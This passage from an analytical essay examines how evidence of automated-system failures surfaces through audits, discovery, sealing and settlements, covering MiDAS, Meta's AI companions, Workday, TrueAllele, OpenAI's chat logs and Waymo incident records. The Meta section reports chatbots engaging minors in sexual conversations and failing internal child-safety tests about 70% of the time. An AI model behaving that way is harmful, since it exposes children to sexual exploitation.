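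The software created some of the mismatches itself. It could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March might appear to have earned wages in both months. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

A group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings later that year. Michigan congressman Sander Levin and other federal officials also pressed it to review its past findings. In December 2016 the agency reported that it had rechecked 22,427 automated findings and that 20,965 of them (93%) did not involve fraud. The parties settled the lawsuit in early 2017, and that August the agency reported on all its fraud findings from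 October 2013 to August 2015.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings rechecked | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The later figure is better than the 93% that people still often quote, because it covers more cases. If the 40,195 include the first batch, about 74% of the remaining automated findings were wrong, a noticeably lower rate than in the first batch.

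These figures have a denominator because the agency had a record of every fraud finding and rechecked them whether or not the person had appealed. The UnitedHealth case has no such review of the denials that nobody appealed.

The 85% is a share of MiDAS's fraud findings, not of all claims for benefits. It means that most of MiDAS's accusations were wrong, but not that the software misjudged most claimants. It also doesn't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed.

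The agency was also reviewing its own findings. Each reversal could mean a refund, and refunds came to about $21 million, so it had a reason to let doubtful findings stand. But it may have reversed some findings because its evidence was too weak, not because the person was honest. Neither problem is likely to account for an error rate this high.

The lower rate in the second row doesn't prove that staff corrected the software's mistakes, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with people involved, more than two in five accusations were wrong.

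Compensation took much longer. In October 2022, nine years after MiDAS started, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action.

### What Meta's staff wrote about AI companions

Unlike the Michigan figures, internal messages can show what people inside an organization knew while mistakes were happening. New Mexico obtained such messages from Meta about "AI companions", chatbots designed for personal or romantic conversation.

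New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that its social media apps were addictive and failed to protect children from predators. He later asked for records about chatbots too. In October 2025 Meta said this was "entirely infeasible" with two months of discovery left, but the state won at a hearing on November 7, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Less than three months later, internal documents about the chatbots were public. Meta was therefore able to produce something useful in the time available, though it may have had to produce less than the state asked for.

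One concern raised by the documents, which became public on January 26, 2026, was that minors could have sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved access for minors even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

The other concern was that adults could create romantic companions that played minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible", according to The Western Journal, a partisan news site that drew on the Guardian's reporting. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, wanted to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

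Zuckerberg's position was more mixed than the Reuters headline suggests. He opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the AI group's leaders had resisted. Much of this evidence is second-hand, consisting of meeting summaries and employees' messages to each other about his views.

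Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". As with the chats that the Raines' lawyers chose, only the full file could show how typical these messages were. But in his reply Stone objected only to the selection and did not dispute the messages' authenticity. They are strong evidence that people responsible for child safety raised the problem at about the time the chatbots came out, in early 2024. Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026, the week before the news coverage of the documents, and said it was working on a new version, according to Briefly's *Meta allowed minors access to sex-talking chatbots despite staff concerns, lawsuit alleges*.

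The messages don't show how many children had harmful conversations, though evidence from the trial came closer. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, described internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. That figure is a share of test conversations, which companies usually design to provoke failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The tests are better evidence that the safeguards were weak and that Meta had the results.

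The jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta. On August 6, 2026, the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health* reported that this money is for a teen mental health fund and that Meta must also change how its apps work. The total of $942 million is less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put at about $60 billion.

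Neither sum Meta was ordered to pay should be cited as a finding about AI companions. Law360 describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the extent of the mental health harm its apps caused, and the chatbots were a late addition to that case, which was about social media. New Mexico also won a $25 billion ruling against Meta in October 2026, but that ruling concerned data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

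### What each case could prove, and how late

| Case | Best evidence | What it could prove | What it left open | From first harm or use to public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The car's own crash data | What the software detected and did in one crash | How often Autopilot fails this way | About six years (2019 to 2025) |
| FST | Source code | An undocumented step that affected many results | Whose result was seriously wrong | About six years (2011 to 2017) |
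| MiDAS | A recheck of all fraud findings in a period | The share of accusations that were wrong | How much fraud it missed | About three years (2013 to 2016) |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* | Internal messages and tests | That staff had warned about the risks | How many children came to harm | About two years (2024 to 2026) |

Only Michigan's evidence gives a failure rate in real use, and it came from a review of the agency's own files, not from discovery. A court or regulator that wants a rate may therefore do better to order a recheck of past decisions than to collect more documents about individual cases. This works best where the right answer can still be established years later, as when an agency rechecks someone's pay records. Nobody can establish what harm a chatbot did to a teenager by rerunning their conversation.

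The delays had different causes. Michigan and Meta were already facing lawsuits when the questions arose, which partly explains why evidence about them came out sooner. FST's code stayed secret until a judge was willing to order its release. In the Tesla case, two years passed before the family sued, two more before the plaintiffs requested the crash data, and well over another year before they recovered it.

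In three of the cases, the system had already changed by the time the public saw the evidence. Michigan had ended fully automated fraud findings, New York had replaced FST for new cases, and Meta had withdrawn its companions from teenagers. The Tesla evidence concerned a 2019 car running 2019 software, so drivers in 2025 would have needed different data to judge how well the current version detected a parked car.

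## Why evidence is often refused, sealed or settled away

More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applications. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked a federal judge in California to break up the group, arguing that for the great majority "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored or screened them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also said the plaintiffs' own expert had not analysed age, because the data they obtained in discovery doesn't include ages.

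The plaintiffs had tried to get better data, in the form of records showing who applied to Workday's customers, what scores the applicants received and who advanced. Workday said the records belonged to its customers, and some customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled for Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The records are on Workday's servers, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the company had a legal right to take them on demand.

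A plaintiff who wants evidence must first explain why it matters, but the facts needed to explain this are often in the evidence itself. A company can therefore object that a request is speculative while holding the files that would show whether the evidence matters. Cen and colleagues call this kind of situation the "privatization of proof".

The same ruling kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs. Workday had first said it had no evaluation data for one tool because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", although it had written in a fact sheet that it tested the tool for bias. The judge held that attorney-client privilege covered the test data, since Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Privilege has a purpose here, because a company that had to hand over every test might run fewer. But the plaintiffs were left without Workday's analysis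 or the records they needed to do their own. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that it stays privileged.

Workday is only partly responsible for the missing evidence. The judge accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delays, an accusation they disputed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful test would compare rejection rates by age, but that requires the missing data. The judge will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

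### Arguments that the plaintiff doesn't need the evidence

Cen and colleagues collected disputes like this from a law textbook, news reports and legal databases. Their cases illustrate the arguments companies and agencies make, but don't show how often courts accept them. The exception is the set of cases about TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. They identified 24 criminal proceedings in which the defence sought its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

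In one of the refusals, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court reversed a trial judge's disclosure order. It reasoned that the defence already understood the program's method, which patents and articles also described. But many different programs can fit the same description, and an error may be in the particular program the lab ran, as it was with New York's DNA software.

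Courts have also accepted existing studies in place of access. Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin after a judge considered his COMPAS risk scores, among other factors. He argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program calculated them. In 2016 the state's supreme court held that the 21 answers drawn from his criminal history, the scores and the developer's public guide gave him enough information. It relied on a study of the tool in New York, while acknowledging that nobody had completed one in Wisconsin. The court required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits instead of ordering disclosure. A defendant cannot use such a warning to determine whether his own score is wrong.

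A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), one of the three TrueAllele cases in which the defence won access. The developer's company or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version of the program used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. The court called the earlier rulings in TrueAllele's favour a "house of cards", because each had relied on much the same evidence from the developer. The 21 refusals therefore shouldn't count as 21 independent judgments that the code was unnecessary.

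The legal test for scientific evidence seems to have made little difference. State courts that ask whether scientists generally accept a method refused to order disclosure in 12 of 13 cases. State courts that use the newer *Daubert* standard, which considers whether a method can be tested, refused in all three of theirs. The three courts that ordered disclosure did so fairly recently, after defence lawyers justified their requests by pointing to errors that outsiders had found when similar software was disclosed.

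### Who made the decision?

An organization may admit that its software is secret but argue that the secrecy doesn't matter because a person made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), two people challenged the refusal of a study permit and a visa. Immigration officers had used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays applications in rows and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The government argued that Chinook was a way of displaying information, and the court agreed. The applicants therefore got neither the officer's notes nor the spreadsheets, which the department deletes every day. The judge said daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to stop.

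The court relied on the government's description of Chinook to decide whether the tool had influenced the officer, which is an empirical question. Even when a tired official is formally free to decide, the order of the columns or a list of prepared refusals can influence the decision.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. They cite a survey of about 800 customers in which Black claimants were 39% more likely to have to send extra paperwork. State Farm says its employees decide each claim individually. If that is right, the software is less relevant and the customers may be unable to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that decisions left to individual managers don't amount to a common policy that a class can challenge.

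The court at first limited discovery to identifying State Farm's tools. The insurer produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that it had nearly two dozen tools. It released no claims data, and the plaintiffs did not learn whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. State Farm then asked the court to decide, based on that record, whether the case could proceed as a class action. In June 2025 the judge refused and ordered a second phase of discovery.

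UnitedHealth likewise says that nH Predict only guides its doctors. That argument is risky because the company's insurance contracts promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Who made them is now the main question in *Lokken*, so UnitedHealth can hardly call evidence on that question irrelevant.

### Secrets, privacy and cost

Companies also object that disclosure could harm them, even when the evidence is relevant. Some of these objections are sound. TrueAllele is sold commercially, so a competitor who obtained its source code could copy years of work, and a court couldn't undo the leak by punishing whoever was responsible.

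A company can set conditions that make access useless. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's maker offered to let the defence's expert read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance. The expert could take only handwritten notes, could not use the internet or electronic devices, and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms ruled out a meaningful review.

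Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores, and to dismiss some of them. In 2017 a judge wrote that the right remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify. This remedy protects both the secret and the people it affects, but it depends on the constitutional right to due process, which binds governments and not private employers or insurers.

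Cost can also be a fair objection, though the party holding the data strongly influences the estimate. In a lawsuit over Michigan's unemployment fraud software, the state agency proposed to open each claimant's record on a screen, print every page and scan the printouts. Opposing lawyers said a single database query would do. The judge would not let the agency treat its most laborious method as the starting point, though he didn't settle the technical argument.

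Plaintiffs can also ask for far too much. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI complained that it faced nearly 500 million requests to admit or deny facts. Courts limit discovery partly to prevent "fishing expeditions", in which a plaintiff with no real claim searches a company's files hoping to find one. If everyone had full access, companies could also sue their rivals just to see their code.

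### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The dispute over OpenAI's chat logs is the largest test so far of how to balance these interests. The New York Times and other newspapers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces them. They needed the logs to see how often ChatGPT did so. In November 2024, almost a year after suing, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all output logs.

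In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users and conflicted with privacy laws. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" like the confidentiality people have with a doctor or lawyer. A second judge upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve logs on September 26, but OpenAI kept the logs it had already saved and continued to preserve those linked to certain news websites.

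In December 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from 20 million conversation logs and hand them over. A protective order limited who could read the logs and for what purpose. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats. That would have protected users better, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's search.

The privacy concern is serious even with names removed, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and families, and a few such details can identify someone. These users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But OpenAI's position is less convincing as a blanket objection, since the company has used people's conversations to train its models.

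The order matters beyond copyright because a large sample of logs could show how often a chatbot fails, which the excerpts in the suicide lawsuits can't. If the 20 million conversations are a random sample, an error that occurs once in a million conversations should appear about 20 times. If an error never appeared in the sample, its true rate would very probably be below one in 6.7 million. But the newspapers' lawyers can use the logs only for their own case. A family suing over a dangerous answer would need a separate order. A researcher would also need one, but has no lawsuit in which to request it.

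### When one kind of access can replace another

Cen and colleagues list seven things that an AI company usually has and a person suing it usually lacks: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of how people used the system, expertise, computing power, and the software infrastructure to run an analysis. Courts and lawyers argue mostly about the first four.

How a company provides access to its files can limit what a plaintiff is able to do with them. OpenAI let the newspapers suing it search its training data only on two virtual machines that it provided. In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results stored on one of the machines disappeared. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI said the newspapers had mishandled the system. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but the file names and folders were lost, so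 the newspapers couldn't rely on it.

The paper's most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who suspects a hiring tool of age bias may not need its source code. She could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and compare the scores, much as reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model. A company might provide a representative sample if it won't release a whole dataset, or allow supervised tests if it won't release code.

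But substitute evidence has to be relevant to the same question as the evidence it replaces. Workday offered the data used to train one of its models to represent skills. That data could help explain how the model works, but it can't show whether the software rejected older applicants more often. In Houston, the teachers' expert examined part of the source code but could not reproduce a score, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the other teachers' pupils.

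### A three-part test for access

The paper proposes a test that judges could use when the two sides can't agree.

1. *Is there a gap that access would close?* The request fails if the plaintiff can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.
2. *Is the request proportionate?* The judge works out the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the legal claim, and uses it as a baseline. The request passes if

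   benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access.

3. *Is there a safer alternative?* The company can offer one, provided it lets the plaintiff prove the same thing and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. It could even withhold the evidence and let the jury assume the worst.

A plaintiff who asks only for the baseline always passes the second step, because the two ratios are then the same. The test's main strength is that confidentiality can't reduce a valid claim to nothing, though it can change the form of access.

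The arithmetic is less persuasive. The paper defines benefit as what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access, and risk as the company's possible loss multiplied by the chance of that loss. If a model would cost $100 million to recreate, its secrecy is worth $100 million to the company, and the chance of a leak is 1%, the ratio of benefit to risk is 100. A $1 million dataset with the same chance of a leak has the same ratio. The cost of recreating the material cancels out against its value to the company, so the result depends only on how likely a leak is. The paper predicts that requests for a full model will fail in most cases, but under its own definitions such a request could pass easily. A judge would do better to ask how much the material would help to prove the claim.

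### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

The request in *Lokken* passes the first step of the test because the company has the internal records, and the patients' denial letters don't show how anyone used nH Predict.

For the second step, the patients need evidence of how closely staff followed the predictions, such as a sample of cases showing the predicted end of care, the actual end and the reviewer's notes. The plaintiffs allege a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If coverage almost always ended on the predicted day, it would be hard to believe that doctors were deciding independently. The source code would add little, because it can't show what a doctor did with the result.

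The court reached a similar position without the test. UnitedHealth had asked to begin with only the named patients, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in her *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, sets out what the company must produce.

| Material | Ruling | What it could show |
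|---|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing home claims since 2017 | Produce | Whether practice changed when nH Predict arrived |
| Documents on the tool's design, purpose and use | Produce | Whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' judgment |
| Pay, evaluation and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors | Produce | Whether staff were under pressure to follow it |
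| Files of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict | Produce | What the company knew about its performance |
| The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool | Withhold | How it reaches a prediction |
| Company-wide revenue and profits | Withhold | Little about who made the decisions |

UnitedHealth had argued that nothing before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, was relevant. Elkins disagreed, citing a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and the tool. The public report therefore helped the patients justify their request for private records. She also rejected requests that were too broad, including one for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee.

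The order shows what the public can lose when access to evidence depends on the legal claim. The patients' remaining claims don't depend on whether nH Predict is accurate, so the court had good legal grounds for letting UnitedHealth withhold the tool's rules and data. But the public would need something like them to find out whether the tool's predictions are any good. Even Cen and colleagues repeat the complaint's 90% error rate, which was not measured.

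UnitedHealth then asked for more time to produce the documents. The patients did not object, and Elkins granted the extension in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

### Evidence that stays with the lawyers

By September 2026, the AI-denial lawsuit against UnitedHealth had forced the company to turn over internal information, as Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The public may still be unable to read it. Under a typical protective order, a company marks files as confidential when it hands them over, and nobody reviews most of those markings unless the other side objects. The other side's lawyers have little reason to object if they can use the files in their case.

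If a lawyer wants to attach a confidential file to a motion, the judge may seal it. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal lawsuits over defective products. In most of those cases, they gave no reason. The lawsuits were mainly about drugs, medical devices and cars, so the figure can't be applied directly to AI, but AI companies have much the same motives for secrecy.

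Settlements sealed by courts are a small share of all secret settlements, because parties usually settle by private contract and never file the agreement. In 2004 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, examined about 289,000 civil cases and found sealed settlement agreements in 0.44% of them. That figure leaves out secret agreements that were never filed.

The lawsuit over Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez's death is a recent example. In 2023 his Tesla hit a fire truck on a California motorway at 70 miles an hour, and data from the wreck showed that he had been using Autopilot. His family alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled him about what the system could do. Tesla blamed Martinez for ignoring its warnings. Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial, but Tesla settled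 on confidential terms in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

The allegations and the judge's rulings remain public, but there was no trial at which engineers and executives might have testified and a jury might have decided whether the system or the driver was to blame. In the *Benavides* case, which did go to trial, jurors watched video from the Tesla itself.

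Character Technologies and Google settled with Megan Garcia and other families in January 2026, also without disclosing the terms. Much of the evidence about the chatbot was already public, because Garcia had quoted the conversations of her son, Sewell Setzer, in her complaint. The settlement mainly kept the companies' internal tests, staff warnings, design records and evidence of Google's role in the app out of public view, so outsiders can't see what the companies knew.

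Families have good reasons to accept such terms. A trial can take years, the plaintiffs may lose, and even if they win, they may face a long appeal, as Benavides's family has. A company may also pay more for silence, because evidence from one case could help the next plaintiff. Both sides can gain from secrecy, and the people who might learn from the evidence have no part in the negotiation. Some settlements fix the problem. After the Houston settlement, teachers no longer risked dismissal over unverifiable scores, but nobody outside the case learned how the formula worked.

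### State rules against secrecy

A few states limit such secrecy where public safety is at stake. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard", and makes private agreements that do so unenforceable. It protects trade secrets only if they have no bearing on the hazard. A Texas court rule from the same year presumes that court records are open. That presumption also covers some unfiled settlements and discovery documents that concern a probable danger to public health or safety. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a similar federal law, but none has passed.

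These rules have limits in AI cases. Federal judges apply their own rules on sealing, and both Garcia's case and *Benavides* were in federal courts in Florida. The Florida law defines a hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again, which could fit a chatbot or a driver assistance system but would hardly fit a program that wrongly denies people benefits. A software company can also update its product during a lawsuit and argue that the danger has passed. The court would then have to decide whether the new version still has the fault, and it might need the company's confidential tests to find out.

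## What the records miss and how to check one against another

Secrecy rules matter only once a failure has been recorded, and many failures never are. An outsider will learn of a failure only if somebody notices it, attributes it to AI and writes it down, and the outsider then thinks to look for the record and can get it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a similar series of filters, and notes that the biases at each filter multiply.

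The table applies five filters to two equally common failures. The probabilities are invented, and each is the chance that a failure passes a filter after passing all the earlier ones.

| Filter | A robotaxi injures a cyclist | A credit model wrongly refuses a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| They attribute it to AI | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Somebody writes it down | 0.90 | 0.50 |
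| An outsider can get the record | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| An outsider looks for it | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| All five | 0.52 | 0.005 |

If each failure happened 1,000 times, outsiders would find about 520 of the injuries and five of the refusals. The injuries would look about 100 times as common as the refusals, even though the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of five at each filter.

Guessing the probabilities is a poor way to correct such counts, because errors in the guesses multiply too. If each of the five guesses is too high by a factor of 1.5, their product is too high by a factor of about 7.6. Comparing separate records of the same events usually works better.

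### Which harms leave a record

Harms pass these filters most easily when they are sudden and physical, happen in a city and have an identifiable victim. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates with a credit model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

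Slow harms are hard to record even when the victim is easy to identify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report. All its cases came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account.

Records can also omit a fact that everyone at the scene knew. Texas's crash form has no box for pregnancy, so Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used software to search about five million of the state's police crash narratives for mentions of it. Even in the best year, officers mentioned pregnancy for only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics. The odds of a mention were about 22 times higher if the driver was hurt.

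Officers seem to record a pregnancy when it affects what they do next, and the same may be true of driver assistance. In a second paper, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) conclude from earlier research that the boxes on crash forms omit a real factor far more often than they record a false one. Driver assistance could be an exception, since some drivers have a reason to blame it.

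### Why trials are not typical disputes

The two sides in a lawsuit also decide together whether their dispute goes to trial. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that tried cases are therefore not a random sample of disputes.

In their model, a case goes to trial if

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*,

where *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *P*_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is what a trial would cost both sides, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the damages at stake. Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost $300,000 more than a settlement. The two estimates must then differ by more than 30 percentage points. If a car's logs plainly show that it ran a red light, both sides may put the plaintiff's chance at about 95%, so they settle. If the logs are ambiguous,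 the plaintiff may say 70% and the company 30%, and the case goes to trial.

Close cases are the most likely to go to trial. Priest and Klein predicted that, if both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will tend to win about half of trials, whatever the legal standard.

The predicted win rate of 50% has not held up well. Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) that nearly all studies have found a different rate. The economist Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible if one side knows more than the other. Priest and Klein also inferred from a trial rate of 1% that 99% of cases settle. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and a better estimate of the settlement rate in the United States is about two-thirds.

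The more basic claim, that tried cases are unusual, has much better support. In a study of medical malpractice claims, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. At those rates, if half of all claims involved an error, about 30% of tried claims would. Some evidence points the other way, including a study of New York City injury cases that found little or no selection in which cases went to trial.

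Like the doctors in the malpractice study, AI companies usually know more than the plaintiff about what went wrong, and a public loss can hurt them beyond the damages because it helps the next plaintiff. Both are reasons to settle the strongest claims. A company that wins most of its trials may therefore have been at fault in most of its disputes, and a verdict like the one in *Benavides* is weak evidence about the cases that Tesla settled.

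Researchers disagree about how much they can still learn from win rates. Klerman and Lee think changes in win rates over time can reveal something about the law, while Gelbach (2016) called their earlier work "unduly optimistic". *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) reports that employment discrimination produces an especially large number of disputes for each one that reaches the top courts, so win rates may be even harder to learn from in cases about hiring software.

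### One city's Waymo incidents in several records

In early 2026 The Frisc compared what different records contained about Waymo's incidents in San Francisco.

| Event | Federal crash data | California DMV reports | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-car crash that killed a man, January 2025 | Not stated | No | Press |
| Cyclist Jenifer Hanki hits an opening door, February 2025 | Yes | No | City injury database and lawsuit, then press |
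| A shop cat called KitKat killed, autumn 2025 | Yes | No | Press, after bystanders saw it |
| Dog hit in the Western Addition, November 2025 | Yes | No | Social media and press |
| Raccoon hit on Highway 280 | Not stated | Yes | None mentioned |
| Vacuum cleaner run over on Bayshore Boulevard | Not stated | Yes | None mentioned |

The DMV's file included reports involving a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner but not a fatal crash, probably because California required crash reports only for testing. Waymo held permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service, and said most of its driving in the state was commercial. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation for each event because the DMV declined to say when Waymo was using each permit.

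The city's injury database included Hanki's crash but left out the second car and the kind of car involved, so a search for Waymo would not have found it. The Frisc could identify the entry because it already knew about the crash from her lawsuit.

California was drafting revised rules at the time that would cover commercial service as well as testing, set a 24-hour deadline for reporting crashes with injuries or deaths, and require companies to report "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an object that isn't there. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that the state has since adopted broader reporting rules. A jump in California's crash reports after the change would therefore be weak evidence that robotaxis had got worse.

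Even a single report can contain two accounts to compare. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the narratives in federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS), then checked the results against the form's other fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The model's classifications, based on the operators' narratives, matched in only seven of these. Anyone who uses AI to summarise company reports may therefore repeat the company's view of who hit whom.

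### Estimating what every list missed

Researchers can also use two incomplete lists of the same kind of event to estimate how many events are on neither list. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second sample.

Suppose list A contains *a* events, list B contains *b*, and *m* events are on both. If the lists are independent, A should contain about the same share of B's events as of all events. That share is *m*/*b*, and it is also *a*/*N*, where *N* is the unknown total. So

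*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

For example, suppose a city logs 60 robotaxi incidents in a year, reporters collect 40 from other sources, and 12 are on both lists. The log contains 12 of the reporters' 40 incidents, or 30%, so its 60 entries should be about 30% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, which leaves about 112 on neither. With only 12 shared incidents, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265.

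The estimate can go badly wrong if the lists aren't independent, as the same two lists show.

| Shared events | Estimated total | What could cause this overlap if the true total is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | The reporters concentrated on places the city doesn't monitor |
| 12 | 200 | Nothing, because the lists are independent |
| 16 | 150 | Serious incidents are more likely to be on both lists |
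| 24 | 100 | The reporters took many of their cases from the city's log |

The third row is a hypothetical case with 100 serious and 100 minor incidents. The city logs 50 of the serious ones and 10 of the minor ones, and the reporters find 30 and 10. Within each group the lists are independent, so they share 15 serious incidents and one minor one. Applied to all the incidents together, the formula gives 60 × 40/16 = 150. Separate estimates for each group give 50 × 30/15 = 100 and 10 × 10/1 = 100, which add up to the correct total of 200. Dividing events by severity is therefore a sensible precaution, although an estimate based on one shared event would be very uncertain in practice.

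Comparing two lists can't establish whether they are independent, so someone has to find out how each was made. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, calls dependence between lists the method's known failure and adds that the classical estimates are too low when some events are easier to record than others. The DMV's testing reports and a list of crashes in commercial service, for example, would share no events because of the reporting rule, and the formula would give no answer.

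Matching errors also change the estimate. If the city log and the reporters' list share 12 incidents but a researcher recognises only eight, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. This is a risk with the federal crash data, which omit the day of the crash.

Ren and colleagues' data on medical devices allow a rough estimate. Of their 903 AI devices, 52 had adverse event reports in the FDA's database, 41 appeared in European safety notices, and 16 were in both sources. The formula gives 52 × 41/16, or about 133 devices with problems serious enough to report. Only 77 were in either source, so about 56 would be missing from both. Manufacturers had recalled 22 devices that appeared in neither source, so a figure in the dozens is plausible. But devices sold only in the United States can't appear in the European notices, which biases the estimate upward, and widely used devices are more likely to be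 in both sources, which biases it downward.

### What hospitals recorded and police did not

Road safety researchers have checked police records against hospital records for decades. Rafe and Das review this work in *Counting the Uncounted* and find large gaps in the police records.

| Place | Result |
|---|---|
| Queensland | About two-thirds of road injuries had no matching police record |
| France | Police had recorded 38% of casualties |
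| New Zealand | Police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of vehicle occupants admitted to hospital |
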